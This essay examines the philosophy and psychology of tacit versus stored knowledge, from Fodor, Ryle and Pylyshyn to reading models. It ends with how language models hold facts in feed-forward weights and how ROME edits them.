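Fodor defended a theory of this kind. His *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968) begins with a deliberately silly account of how we tie our shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library, and when we want to tie our shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*. When he reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, he presses a button marked with the same words. The button sets off wheels, cogs and levers that make the hand take hold of the lace.

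An obvious objection is that we must now explain how the little man does his job. Fodor replies that the instructions provide the explanation, and that the little man only stands in for mechanisms psychologists can't yet describe. Psychologists make progress by replacing him with several little men who each have less to do. He might, for example, telephone a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers have narrower jobs, such as looking for traces of shoelace or bending the fingers of the left hand. The process ends with elementary operations, which the system simply performs.

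Fodor used a regress argument himself in the same paper. He argued that the instructions for speaking Latin well can't be distinct from the instructions for speaking Latin. Otherwise there would have to be another set for speaking "Latin well" well, and so on. His reply to Ryle avoids a similar regress only if the little men get simpler at each stage. LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi* states this condition and quotes Dennett's remark that a theorist gets rid of clever little men by organising "armies of such idiots" to do the work. Eventually the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them.

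The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects to attempts of this kind to stop the regress. If a system can apply a rule without intelligence, it is unclear why anyone needed the rule to explain intelligence. But a stored rule can explain why a system does one thing when the same machinery could have done another. If someone swaps the little man's volume on tying shoes for one on bow ties, the same man and the same buttons may produce a bow tie instead of a tied shoe.

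Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, raises a more fundamental objection to the version of the reply in Fodor's later book *The Language of Thought*. She argues that Ryle was asking what it is for an action to be intelligent, while Fodor explains what causes such an action. In her view, if rules in a computer reduce to built-in causal processes, that shows only that a computer is a poor model of intelligent action. She compares the search for rationality inside the head to a Martian's attempt to explain a penny's purchasing power by examining the penny in a laboratory.

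This seems a fair criticism of Fodor if he meant to explain what makes an action rational. It doesn't affect the argument about the inference engine, because that argument concerns only what produces an output, such as the cogs that get the lace into the hand, and not whether anyone would call the result intelligent.

A related worry is that an entry can't mean anything to a machine unless a part of the machine understands it, and that this part would need entries of its own. Stabler (1981), in *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, rejects the assumption behind this worry. The states of a calculator's memory represent numbers because people find it useful to interpret them that way. Inside the machine, they only affect what happens next, in ways that correspond to arithmetic. A process can therefore read an entry without understanding it, as long as the entry affects what the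 process does. But some process does have to respond. Stabler discusses a signal in locusts that accurately encodes the position of the wings. When researchers replaced it with random input, the insects flew as well as before, so the information in the signal apparently did nothing for flight.

### How small the fixed part can be

A universal machine can run any program supplied to it as data, so it is the natural place to look for the minimum information that must be hard-wired. LibreTexts lists three things that the designer of a computing device must decide: the basic operations, the objects they work on, and a control scheme that determines which operation comes next.

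Alan Turing described the first universal machine in 1936. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of fixed responses. A line of the table might be "in state 3, on reading 1, write 0, move left and go to state 5". If someone writes another machine's table on the tape, the universal machine will imitate that machine. Its own table is built into it. This table can be short. Marvin Minsky described a universal machine in 1962 whose seven states and four symbols need at most 28 lines, and Yurii Rogozhin later found one with only 22.

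A computer can even work with only one type of instruction. For example, each instruction could subtract the number at one address from the number at another, then jump to a third address if the result is zero or less, and otherwise go on to the next instruction. Modus ponens, the rules of chess and the 15 letter-sound rules can all be data for this computer. But circuitry has to find the current instruction, do the subtraction, test the result and move to the right next instruction. The computer must also be able to change its memory, or it couldn't store results, and the data must affect what it does next, or it would do the same thing with every program.

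Engineers rarely build computers like this, because programs for them are long and slow. A larger set of built-in operations saves time, so engineers usually base the size of a real machine's fixed part on efficiency.

Dennett stated the general point in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983). He called information explicit in a system if the system contains a physical formula that expresses it and a mechanism for reading the formula, and implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit. A system has tacit know-how if it is built to do something without a formula for doing it. Dennett credited Ryle with seeing that explicit representations depend on tacit know-how, because a system that had to look up how to use each formula would never use any.

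One of his examples is a pocket calculator. Suppose it multiplies 6 by 7 by adding up sevens. While it works, it holds explicit representations of the running totals. It doesn't need a formula for multiplying, because its circuits are arranged so that the totals follow one another correctly.

### What follows for explanations

A complete explanation of an output has to mention something the system does without reading an instruction to do it. Citing only the first three entries to explain why the second engine wrote "the toaster won't start" leaves out part of the cause, because the same entries printed on paper wouldn't have written anything. An explanation that cites only executed rules need not have this gap, as the converter machine shows, which supports Cummins's claim that such explanations are more basic.

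Most explanations aren't meant to be complete. MYCIN's answers to WHY left out the inference engine. This was reasonable when a physician wanted to know why the program had asked one question and not another, because the engine worked the same way for both and the rules differed. The regress argument gives no reason to think such an answer is false or useless.

The regress argument also doesn't show *which* information is hard-wired in a particular system. Modus ponens is in the circuits of one toaster engine and in the knowledge base of the other, and both engines are consistent with the argument. A psychologist therefore can't infer from the argument that people have built-in rules of logic or grammar.

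The argument also does not establish how much information is hard-wired. It requires at least one process that acts without reading a rule, but sets no upper limit. A 22-line table and the string-response machine, with its 125 recordings, both meet this requirement. Finding where a real system lies between these extremes requires examining it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the hard-wired part counts as information. Ryle would say that it doesn't, and Ramsey would call it a disposition. Dennett was willing to call it tacit representation, and Elena Spitzer, who defends a distinction of his, recommends that AI researchers shift their attention from explicit to tacit representations. The regress argument shows only that something must happen without an instruction, which is also true of a falling stone, so it can't settle this dispute.

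A better reason to say that a hard-wired step contains information is that the step can be wrong about something. Suppose the first engine had a circuit that inferred X from Y and "if X then Y". It would conclude that the toaster was unplugged whenever the toaster didn't start, even when the real fault was a broken heating element. We could say the circuit contains the false information that only an unplugged toaster fails to start, but that is too narrow, because the circuit would make the same mistake about any subject. The applier in the second engine is harder to describe this way. It can malfunction by copying a sentence incorrectly, but if it correctly applies a bad rule from the knowledge base, the mistake is in the rule.

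## Tests for whether information is stored

An engineer can find out how much of a pronouncing machine is hard-wired by opening it and tracing what each part does. Psychologists can rarely do this with a person, and ordinary outputs don't show how much is hard-wired. But a system with stored information may react differently from one with hard-wired information when someone tells it something new, sets it another task, times it or damages it. The table shows how five such tests apply to information such as the letter-sound rules.

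| Test | If the information is stored | If it is hard-wired | Where the test misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revision** | One message can change it for every case at once | Someone has to rebuild or retrain a part | Nothing may be able to write to the store |
| **Reuse** | Several processes can read it | It serves only the process it belongs to | Many stores have a single reader |
| **Failed retrieval** | A search can miss an entry that a better cue later finds | There is no search to fail | A loose connection also comes and goes |
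| **Time cost** | A search takes longer as the store grows | Extra items needn't cost any time | A search that goes straight to an address doesn't slow down |
| **Selective damage** | Losing the reader disables every entry but leaves the entries intact | Losing a circuit affects only its own cases | Losing one entry looks like losing one circuit |

### Damage, forgetting and delay

Damaging a single item doesn't distinguish the rule-table machine from the converter machine, because losing the B entry and losing the B circuit spoil the same 25 strings. Breaking the search process that reads the rule table is more informative, because the machine then can't pronounce anything, but a separate spelling program that reads the same table still works. The converter machine has no such search process. A broken loudspeaker would look the same from outside as a broken search, so the engineer has to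 rule that out first.

A search can also fail for a while and then succeed. Suppose a fault makes the search stop after the tenth entry. The machine can't pronounce the last five letters in the table until the fault is repaired, but nobody has to re-enter the rules. Human memory often behaves like this. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read people definitions of rare words. When participants felt a word was on the tip of their tongue, they guessed its first letter correctly 57 percent of the time, so they had some information about a word they couldn't produce.

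A loose wire leading to the B circuit would also cause a temporary failure, so recovery alone doesn't show that a search took place. Recovery after a cue is better evidence, because a cue can give a search a new starting point but can't fix a loose wire. This still isn't conclusive, because some neural networks can complete a whole pattern from part of it. In such a network, a cue helps by supplying more of the pattern, and no separate process searches through a list.

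In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn describes the method of the best-known timing experiment, Saul Sternberg's from 1966. Participants memorised a few items, such as the letters G, A, F and T, then saw a single letter and pressed one button if it was in the set and another if it wasn't. Each extra item in the set added the same amount of time, about 38 milliseconds in Sternberg's data, as expected if people search the items one by one. The increase was the same whether the answer was yes or no. If the search had stopped at the matching item, it would have covered only about half the set on average when the answer was yes, and each extra item would have added half as much time as when the answer was no. Sternberg inferred that the search always runs to the end of the set, although people aren't aware of searching.

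The inference depends on assumptions about the machinery. James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a system that compares the letter with every item at once can slow down in the same way if the comparisons share limited resources. Delay also isn't always a sign of storage. In one of his exercises, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. It may store that answer and work out the others. Timing can therefore help to choose between two detailed proposals about a system, but no particular speed is typical of stored information.

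### Information with only one use

Evans's remark that a belief serves many projects suggests testing whether a system can use the same information for other purposes. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had already developed a similar idea in detail. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can lead to almost any other if the person has suitable further beliefs. He contrasts them with *subdoxastic* states, which help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

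His main example is grammar. Suppose that every speaker of English stores a certain grammatical rule. A linguist who believes that this is a rule of English, and that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if it is, will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker can accept the same conditional without drawing this conclusion. She uses her stored rule to understand sentences whenever she listens to someone, but the rule can't combine with her opinions about Chomsky.

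Stich finds the same isolation in an experiment by the psychologist Eckhard Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one with her pupils enlarged. The men found her more attractive in that picture but couldn't say why. Something in them had registered the difference. Yet if one of these men had also noticed that her earlobes were larger in the same picture, he probably would not have concluded that several of her features were larger. He would have concluded this if he had also believed that her pupils were larger.

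These cases show that information can affect behaviour without being generally available, but not that it is hard-wired. In the grammar example, Stich assumes for the sake of argument that speakers store the rules, although he suspects that they don't. On that assumption, the rules are stored even though they aren't generally available. A system's failure to reuse information is therefore poor evidence that the information is hard-wired.

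Successful reuse is better evidence of storage, but a designer could have built the same information into two circuits, one for pronouncing and one for spelling. An engineer can test for this by combining reuse with revision. She changes the sound of B in the pronouncing task and checks whether the machine also spells differently. The spelling will change if both tasks use one table, but not if each has its own circuits. Model editing, in which researchers change a language model's answer about one fact, allows a similar check.

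### The box that sends pulses

Pylyshyn made revision into a general method. To illustrate the problem it is meant to solve, he describes a box of unknown construction that sends out long and short electrical pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, and the order is reversed only after the signal long-short-long-short. Someone who studied the box for months could easily write a program that reproduces this pattern, and might think the program described how the box works.

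The box is transmitting English text in Morse code. Two short pulses stand for I, one short pulse stands for E, and long-short-long-short stands for C. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted German or French text, the pattern would disappear, even though the wiring would be the same. We therefore learn almost nothing about how the box works from the program that reproduced the pattern. To explain the pattern, we have to know what the pulses represent.

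Pylyshyn uses the box to distinguish two sources of regular behaviour. One is the *cognitive architecture*, his term for a mind's functional architecture, which doesn't change directly when a person learns a fact, draws a conclusion or makes a decision. The other is what the person represents. The box's architecture limits it to long and short pulses, and the text determines which pulses it sends.

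A pattern can depend on stored information even if the system doesn't store the rule that describes the pattern, so testing for that dependence doesn't quite distinguish a stored rule from a hard-wired one. For example, the box may contain the spellings of "field" and "receive" without containing any statement about I and E. The spelling rule then merely describes what those words have in common.

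Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, proposes a criterion he calls *cognitive penetrability* for telling whether a pattern in people's behaviour depends on what they represent or is fixed by the architecture. The experimenter changes what people believe about the situation or the task, for instance by giving them different instructions. If the pattern changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief, it depends on what they represent. The change has to make sense in this way because behaviour can also change for other reasons. Alcohol, for example, can slur a person's speech without giving her a reason to slur it.

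Understanding a pronoun passes the test. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", most people take "he" to be John. But if they know that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they may well take "he" to be Fred, even though their language mechanism hasn't changed. A visual illusion usually fails the test. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

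Information can fail the test without being hard-wired. Pylyshyn points out that people often keep a belief after being told it is false. He therefore treats impenetrability as necessary but not sufficient for attributing a pattern to the architecture. A table on a read-only chip is an even clearer case of stored information that fails the test, since a process reads it at every use but nothing the system learns can alter it.

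A system can also pass the test without storing the information if training counts as a change of belief, since retraining a converter machine changes it to fit the evidence. But the machine needs examples of the new sound, while a person can change how she reads a pronoun after hearing one sentence about a promise. This suggests that she combined the sentence with information she already had.

### Scanning an imagined map

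Psychologists have argued about this criterion mainly in debates about mental images. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser asked people to memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. The participants then closed their eyes, pictured the map and concentrated on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they looked for it in their image and pressed a button on reaching it. Their response times increased almost linearly with the distance between the two landmarks on the map.

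According to Kosslyn, a mental image preserves distances. The image is spread out in something that works like a space, so moving attention farther across it takes longer. On this account, the increase in time with distance is hard-wired, because people don't have to consult the information that longer distances take longer.

Pylyshyn's explanation is that the participants know how long it takes to look across a real map, so when asked to imagine scanning one, they make the imagined scan last about as long as a real one would. He compares this to asking someone to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If she finished in ten seconds, we would say that she hadn't done what we asked. Pylyshyn calls this knowledge "tacit", a word he uses for beliefs about how a scene would look, which people can't always report, rather than for Davies's shared internal cause.

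He tested this by changing the task. In one experiment, he and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each landmark. Whenever a participant switched one light on, another went off. The participants then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit place. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, participants concentrated on one place, then on a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. They had to consult their image to answer, but distance again made no difference to their response times.

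Critics told Pylyshyn that the outcome was obvious, since nobody has to scan an image if they don't want to. He agreed, and asked why so many researchers had then taken the original result to reveal how the mind is built. But both of his experiments removed the reason to scan. A defender of Kosslyn can say that attention sometimes jumps and sometimes moves gradually, and that the image's layout determines the time only when attention moves gradually. Pylyshyn replies that someone then has to specify when the layout matters, and he suspects it matters only when people think they are supposed to imitate scanning.

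His experiments show that finding something in a mental image needn't take longer when it is further away, but not that a belief determines how long people take when they do scan. Showing this would require an experiment in which people still scan but have different beliefs about how long scanning takes.

In a commentary published with Pylyshyn's article, Kosslyn, William Thompson and Giorgio Ganis object that beliefs could produce a result without actually doing so, and that some effects seem to involve facts people don't know. For example, people see slanted stripes less sharply than upright or level ones, and the same difference appears when they imagine the stripes. Few people outside a laboratory have ever noticed this difference. They also cite a study in which people often failed to predict the results of imagery experiments. Pylyshyn had already argued that predicting an experiment's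 result draws on a person's theory of psychology, whereas imitating a scene draws on her memory of what seeing it is like. This answers the study of predictions better than it answers the example of the stripes.

Kosslyn and his colleagues call the criterion a "red herring", because beliefs can influence imagery without being responsible for all its properties. This seems right. A driver's beliefs determine where she steers, but not how tightly the car can turn. If a new instruction changes the pattern, it may have changed what people used their imagery to do without changing how the imagery works.

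Both sides accept that other theories could explain the scanning times, so Kosslyn and his colleagues turn to the brain, where parts of the visual cortex are laid out like a map of what the eye sees. They report that magnetic stimulation near this area impaired both imagery and vision. In another study, imagining an upright or a sideways bow-tie shape activated the same parts of the map as seeing the shape in that position. Pylyshyn answers that a map in the cortex can't explain a distance effect that appears or disappears depending on the instructions. The two claims are compatible, because images may use a map in the cortex even if the 1978 scanning times came from what people knew about looking at maps.

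Pylyshyn also used the criterion to argue that beliefs can't affect the early stages of vision. Dresp-Langley (1999) objects that no experiment could refute this, since researchers can only infer what happened at an early stage from evidence they collect after perception is complete. Recordings from the visual cortex weaken this objection, but researchers still have to interpret them, because a belief may have changed where a person was attending before the picture appeared.

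### Does a grammar control speech like a program?

The same difficulty arises for the claim that speakers store a grammar. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, accepts that a computer could have a grammar in its memory and that this grammar could govern its use of language, but he denies there is evidence that people are computers of this kind. He argues that the evidence linguists had cited does not support the view that a grammar governs our language processing as a program governs a programmed machine. They had cited people's ability to understand sentences, the formal properties of grammatical rules and the way children acquire a language.

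It is hard to tell whether a system stores a rule from its outputs and the effects of losing that rule. The converter machine matches the rule-table machine in its outputs and in the effects of losing one letter rule, yet it has no table. Stabler suggests that people's linguistic abilities could likewise be explained without mentioning any explicit representation of the rules.

Several commentators replied in the same journal. Morton, in *On levels*, largely agrees with Stabler that a theory of *what* a system computes never implies a particular account of *how*. He adds that psychologists needn't wait for linguists to finish their grammar, because they can study one component of language processing at a time. The linguist Thomas Roeper objects that Stabler is too fond of the comparison with computers. He thinks linguistic theory is still partly intuitive and its concepts aren't yet exact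 enough for such strict deductions. He also notes, correctly, that Stabler hasn't shown that brains don't represent grammars, but Stabler claimed only that the evidence doesn't show that they do.

Another reply, in a commentary printed just before Morton's, compares two kinds of video game machine. An arcade machine plays only *Pac-Man* unless someone alters its circuits, whereas a home console plays whatever game is on the cartridge. Children seem to acquire the central principles of grammar without enough evidence to learn them, so those principles may be hard-wired. But people speak thousands of languages, and their brains apparently don't differ in any relevant way, so the details of each language may be stored more like a game on a cartridge.

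It is sensible to distinguish what is innate from what is learned, but learned information can be hard-wired too. To show that a child's English is stored like data on a cartridge, we would need evidence that some process reads its rules, not just the fact that the child could have learned Japanese instead.

In *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar*, Berwick and Weinberg (1985) answer a later article by Stabler, which asked why a grammar that linguists choose for its simplicity should have anything to do with how people process sentences. They say linguists prefer simple grammars because children can learn them from limited evidence. They also argue that the best theory would use a single representation for learning, speaking and understanding, and that anyone who thinks each activity has its own representation should provide evidence.

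This is a reuse argument, though Berwick and Weinberg offer it as a working hypothesis, not a finding. Their work also shows the limits of timing evidence. Many researchers had rejected the use of transformational grammar in sentence processing because its extra steps didn't seem to slow listeners down. But Berwick and Weinberg had designed a procedure that follows the grammar's rules quite closely and still predicts processing times correctly. Whether a rule adds processing time depends on the machine that applies it, so a missing delay is weak evidence that the rule plays no part.

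Later experiments provide better evidence that people represent the structure of sentences. Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, describes a study in which participants read aloud sentences such as "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store". When they later described a picture of someone giving something away, they tended to use the same structure ("gave a toy to Oliver" instead of "gave Oliver a toy"). The sentences shared almost no words, and moving a computer to a store isn't giving it to anyone, so the structure itself seems to have carried over. In other studies, ungrammatical word order changed electrical activity in the brain after about 125 milliseconds, while a word that was grammatical but odd in meaning changed it after about 400.

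Pereplyotchik concludes that the rules of grammar are also represented, partly because the plausible computer models of sentence processing all seem to need them. This conclusion is less secure, because a listener, like Cummins's chess device, could represent the structure of the sentence she hears while merely executing the rules that build it. Pereplyotchik allows for implicit representations of rules and argues that a processing procedure can use these as data. But the priming and brain studies show only that listeners build the structures, which a model with its rules compiled into its procedures could also do.

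### Two models of reading aloud

English spelling makes the pronouncing machine's task much harder. Most words follow letter-sound rules, but PINT doesn't rhyme with MINT, and HAVE doesn't rhyme with SAVE. A good reader can pronounce both these exceptions and made-up words such as MAVE. Two computer models explain this ability very differently.

Max Coltheart and colleagues published the *dual-route cascaded model*, or DRC, in 2001. One route has a list of letter-sound rules. A procedure works through the letters from left to right and finds the rules that match, so this route is a larger version of the rule-table machine. The other route recognises whole words and handles exceptions such as PINT. Each known word has its own unit, and all the units respond to the letters at the same time. In this respect the route is more like the string-response machine, although psychologists usually say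 that it looks words up in a mental dictionary.

In 1996, David Plaut and colleagues published a network that pronounces written words without a list of rules. Its first version had 105 units for spelling, 61 for sounds and 100 in between. They trained it on about 3,000 one-syllable words by repeatedly adjusting the connections to reduce its errors. It learned to pronounce both the regular words and the exceptions, and it pronounced made-up words about as well as people do. It uses the same connections for all these words, and no part of it reads a rule about any letter.

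Both models explain why people take longer to read exceptions, especially rare ones. In DRC, the two routes produce conflicting pronunciations of PINT, and the whole-word route takes longer to override the other if the word is rare. In the network, training on the many words like MINT adjusts the connections toward their pronunciation, and PINT does little to counter this if it rarely comes up in training.

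Both models can also explain two contrasting effects of brain damage. Patients with surface dyslexia read regular and made-up words well but tend to pronounce PINT to rhyme with MINT. Patients with phonological dyslexia read familiar words but struggle with made-up ones. Many researchers took this as evidence that rules and words are separate, and damaging one route or the other in DRC reproduces it. Plaut and colleagues found that removing parts of their network didn't reproduce the most severe surface dyslexia. They came closer by training the network with help from a second pathway, through the meanings of words, and then removing that help. They attributed phonological dyslexia to damage to the direct pathway from spelling to sound. Patients then have to read through meaning, which doesn't help with made-up words because they have none.

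Other evidence separates the models. Extra letters slow people down much more when they read made-up words than when they read familiar ones. An exception at the start of a word, as in CHEF, also tends to cause more delay than one near the end. DRC predicts both effects because its rules work from left to right, reaching the later letters only after the other route has had time to recognise a familiar word. The 1996 network processes all the letters at once, so its design gives no such reason for early exceptions to cause more delay. Marco Zorzi argued in 2000 that the words used to test the position of exceptions differed in other ways, and that a network without left-to-right processing could reproduce the result. In 2003, Martha Roberts and colleagues controlled for those differences and still found the effect.

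The network better explains how people read words that follow the rules but have irregular neighbours. Robert Glushko showed in 1979 that people read WAVE more slowly than WADE, although both are regular, apparently because WAVE looks like HAVE. A strict rule treats the two words alike. DRC can produce some of this influence through its whole-word route, but in the network it results directly from training, because learning HAVE and learning WAVE adjust many of the same connections.

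None of these results really tests whether the rules are stored. The effects of length and position show that people process letters in order, but a converter machine that took in letters one at a time could show them too. Glushko's result counts against strict rules, but a table could hold several sounds for each group of letters, with a strength for each. In 2007 Conrad Perry, Johannes Ziegler and Zorzi combined a whole-word route with a trained network that receives groups of letters from left to right. Their model has no list of letter-sound rules, yet it reproduces both the effects of order and the influence of neighbours like HAVE.

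A revision test would be more direct. If an experimenter tells a fluent reader that B will sound like /v/ for the next ten minutes, she can immediately read BAT as "vat", presumably by keeping the new rule in mind and consulting it. In that case, the new rule is stored. She will probably also be slow and sometimes say "bat" by mistake. The mistakes suggest that whatever normally makes her say /b/ is still working and that the instruction hasn't changed it. Her usual rule for B could be hard-wired, or it could be stored but impossible to overwrite with a single sentence.

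## Facts in the weights of a language model

Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", most language models continue with "Paris". No programmer wrote an instruction or an entry about the tower, so reading the program doesn't show whether this information is stored or hard-wired. But unlike psychologists who study readers, researchers who study a language model can record every number inside it while it runs, change any of them and run the same sentence again.

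A language model's *weights* are connection strengths that it learned in training and that stay fixed while it runs. Its *activations* are the values it computes from a particular input. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward* part, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

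A language model has to learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as an individual fact, because no general rule about towers implies it. The model can still apply the fact generally, since one component could be responsible for the answer "Paris" in all sentences that ask for the tower's location, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". A model with a separate response for each sentence would resemble the string-response machine.

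### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of a model's weights, work as memories. If we leave out some constant terms, a feed-forward layer turns an input vector **x** into

FF(**x**) = *f*(**x** · Kᵀ) · V

K and V are tables of weights. Each row of K is a *key*, and the matching row of V is its *value*. The layer first measures how well **x** fits each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The function *f* then replaces any negative sum with zero, which gives the key's *coefficient*. Finally, the layer multiplies each value by its key's coefficient and adds up the results.

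For example, suppose the input has only two numbers. The first is positive if the text is about the Eiffel Tower and negative if it is about the Brandenburg Gate. The second is positive if the next word should be a place. Each memory's value gives scores for the words "Paris", "Berlin" and "iron". For the input (2, 1), a layer with three memories works as follows.

| Key | Fit with (2, 1) | Coefficient | Value (Paris, Berlin, iron) | Contribution |
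|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | (2, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The total is (6, 0, 1), so the layer favours "Paris". If the input were (−2, 1), only the third key would fit, and the layer would favour "Berlin".

Geva and colleagues looked for such memories in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and found the 25 pieces of training text that fitted each key best. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text that ended in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most matched the word that came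 next in its key's best-fitting text up to 3.5 percent of the time. This is far more than the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but for most values the two words differed.

The memories also worked in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the memories in a layer. In at least 68 percent of the examples, the highest-scoring word for the whole layer was not the highest-scoring word for any single memory.

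Newer models use a slightly different formula, in which another set of weights rescales each coefficient. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on such models, including Google's Gemma-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1. People could interpret the memories about as easily as the features that researchers extract by training an extra network. But on their own, the ten most active memories in a middle layer accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in the layer's output in the smaller Gemma model and 24 percent in Llama. A fact in these models therefore seems unlikely to depend on one memory in the way that the sound of B depends on one entry.

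### Does anything look the fact up?

The model runs every feed-forward layer on every token, although the word "memory" suggests that some process consults these layers only when a fact is needed. If the text is "two plus two is", the layer still compares its input with the key for the Eiffel Tower, and the coefficient is at or near zero. In this respect a key and its value resemble the B circuit in the converter machine, which is always connected to the keyboard but is inactive unless the letter is B.

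A better argument for calling the fact stored is that the layer performs the same multiplication whatever numbers K and V contain, and the computer's processor has to fetch those numbers from its memory chips. The weights are therefore stored information for the processor, as the queen rule was for the interpreter in Cummins's example. But no process in the language model searches the weights for a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

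The layer also resembles the read-only memory chip in some ways. K turns an input into a pattern of coefficients, much as the chip's decoder selects a row, and V turns that pattern into an output. But the chip's decoder would work equally well with any contents, while K's keys come from training on particular subjects. No other layer can read V, so a fact in layer 10 can affect only a vector that passes through that layer. The fact is therefore hard-wired for the model under the definitions used here, although its key and value make it look more like a table entry than most circuits do.

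### Davies's objection to networks

A model that doesn't store a fact could still tacitly know it in Davies's sense, if one component is a causal common factor in how the model processes all the sentences that call for the fact. In 1990 Davies argued that networks with distributed representations could not meet his conditions. Budding explains that the obstacle was the condition Davies called *syntactic structure*, which requires inputs that share a meaning to also share a physical property that makes the system process them in the same way. In the pronouncing machine, every string that begins with B starts with the same key press, so the same circuit can respond each time.

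A distributed network represents each item as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern can change with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If no part of the pattern stays the same, different components may process the word on different occasions, and there may be no common cause.

Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. Her weaker condition requires only that the model give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings. Two slightly different vectors for "coffee" can then match the same key, so one component can respond to both. She thinks current language models meet this condition because they learn similar vectors for words with similar meanings.

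Similar vectors make a common cause possible but don't guarantee one. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar meanings too, but the model has to treat them differently when someone asks which city has the Eiffel Tower. It must ignore some small differences between vectors and respond to others. Whether it does so through one component is a separate question, as Budding recognises, and only experiments on a model's internals can settle it.

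Nardi Lam argued in 2022 that this question matters for explaining AI systems in general. An explanation of a system's output usually expresses a rule, such as "pictures with pointed ears are cats". On Lam's view, the explanation is about the system itself only if researchers can locate the rule inside it, and anyone who gives such an explanation is claiming that the system tacitly knows the rule. A simple formula that imitates the system's outputs doesn't support this claim, for the same reason that Fodor's simulations couldn't show which pronouncing machine was in the box. Budding says that Lam doesn't show that neural networks can have tacit knowledge, so Budding looks for evidence that they do.

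### Changing one fact

Her evidence comes from model editing, in which researchers change a network's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to locate the facts with a method called causal tracing. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", and it usually stopped giving that answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one activation to its original value. If the model gave the answer again, that activation carried information the model needed.

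Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single original state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect seemed to come from the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that these layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

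To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only the second table of weights in one feed-forward layer. We can write W for this table and think of it as something that should return a value **v** when given a key **k**. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds the key **k**\* that the model produces for "Space Needle" and a value **v**\* that makes it answer "Paris". It then changes W so that W**k**\* = **v**\*, while disturbing the other values as little as possible. In the simplest case, the layer's output for any other key **k** changes by

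(**v**\* − W**k**\*) × (**k**\* · **k**) / (**k**\* · **k**\*)

If **k** is perpendicular to **k**\*, the fraction is 0 and the output stays the same. If **k**\* is (1, 0) and **k** is (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so the subject with key **k** gets 60 percent of a change meant only for the subject with key **k**\*. The full method reduces this interference by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

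Davies's worry about context applies here too, because the key for "Space Needle" varies with the words before it. Meng and colleagues averaged the key over about 50 short random openings. Edits based on this average also work in other sentences, so the key can't vary so much that every context needs its own. This supports the claim that similar vectors can be enough.

They then inserted false facts into models and tested whether each model preferred the new answer in the edited sentence and in paraphrases of it, and whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. The table gives the percentage of successes for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the new fact, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change.

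| GPT-J | New answer, edited sentence | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before editing** | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| **Fine-tuning** | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| **Constrained fine-tuning** | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| **ROME** | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the answer for nearly every similar subject, and constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. Only ROME avoided both problems. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy.

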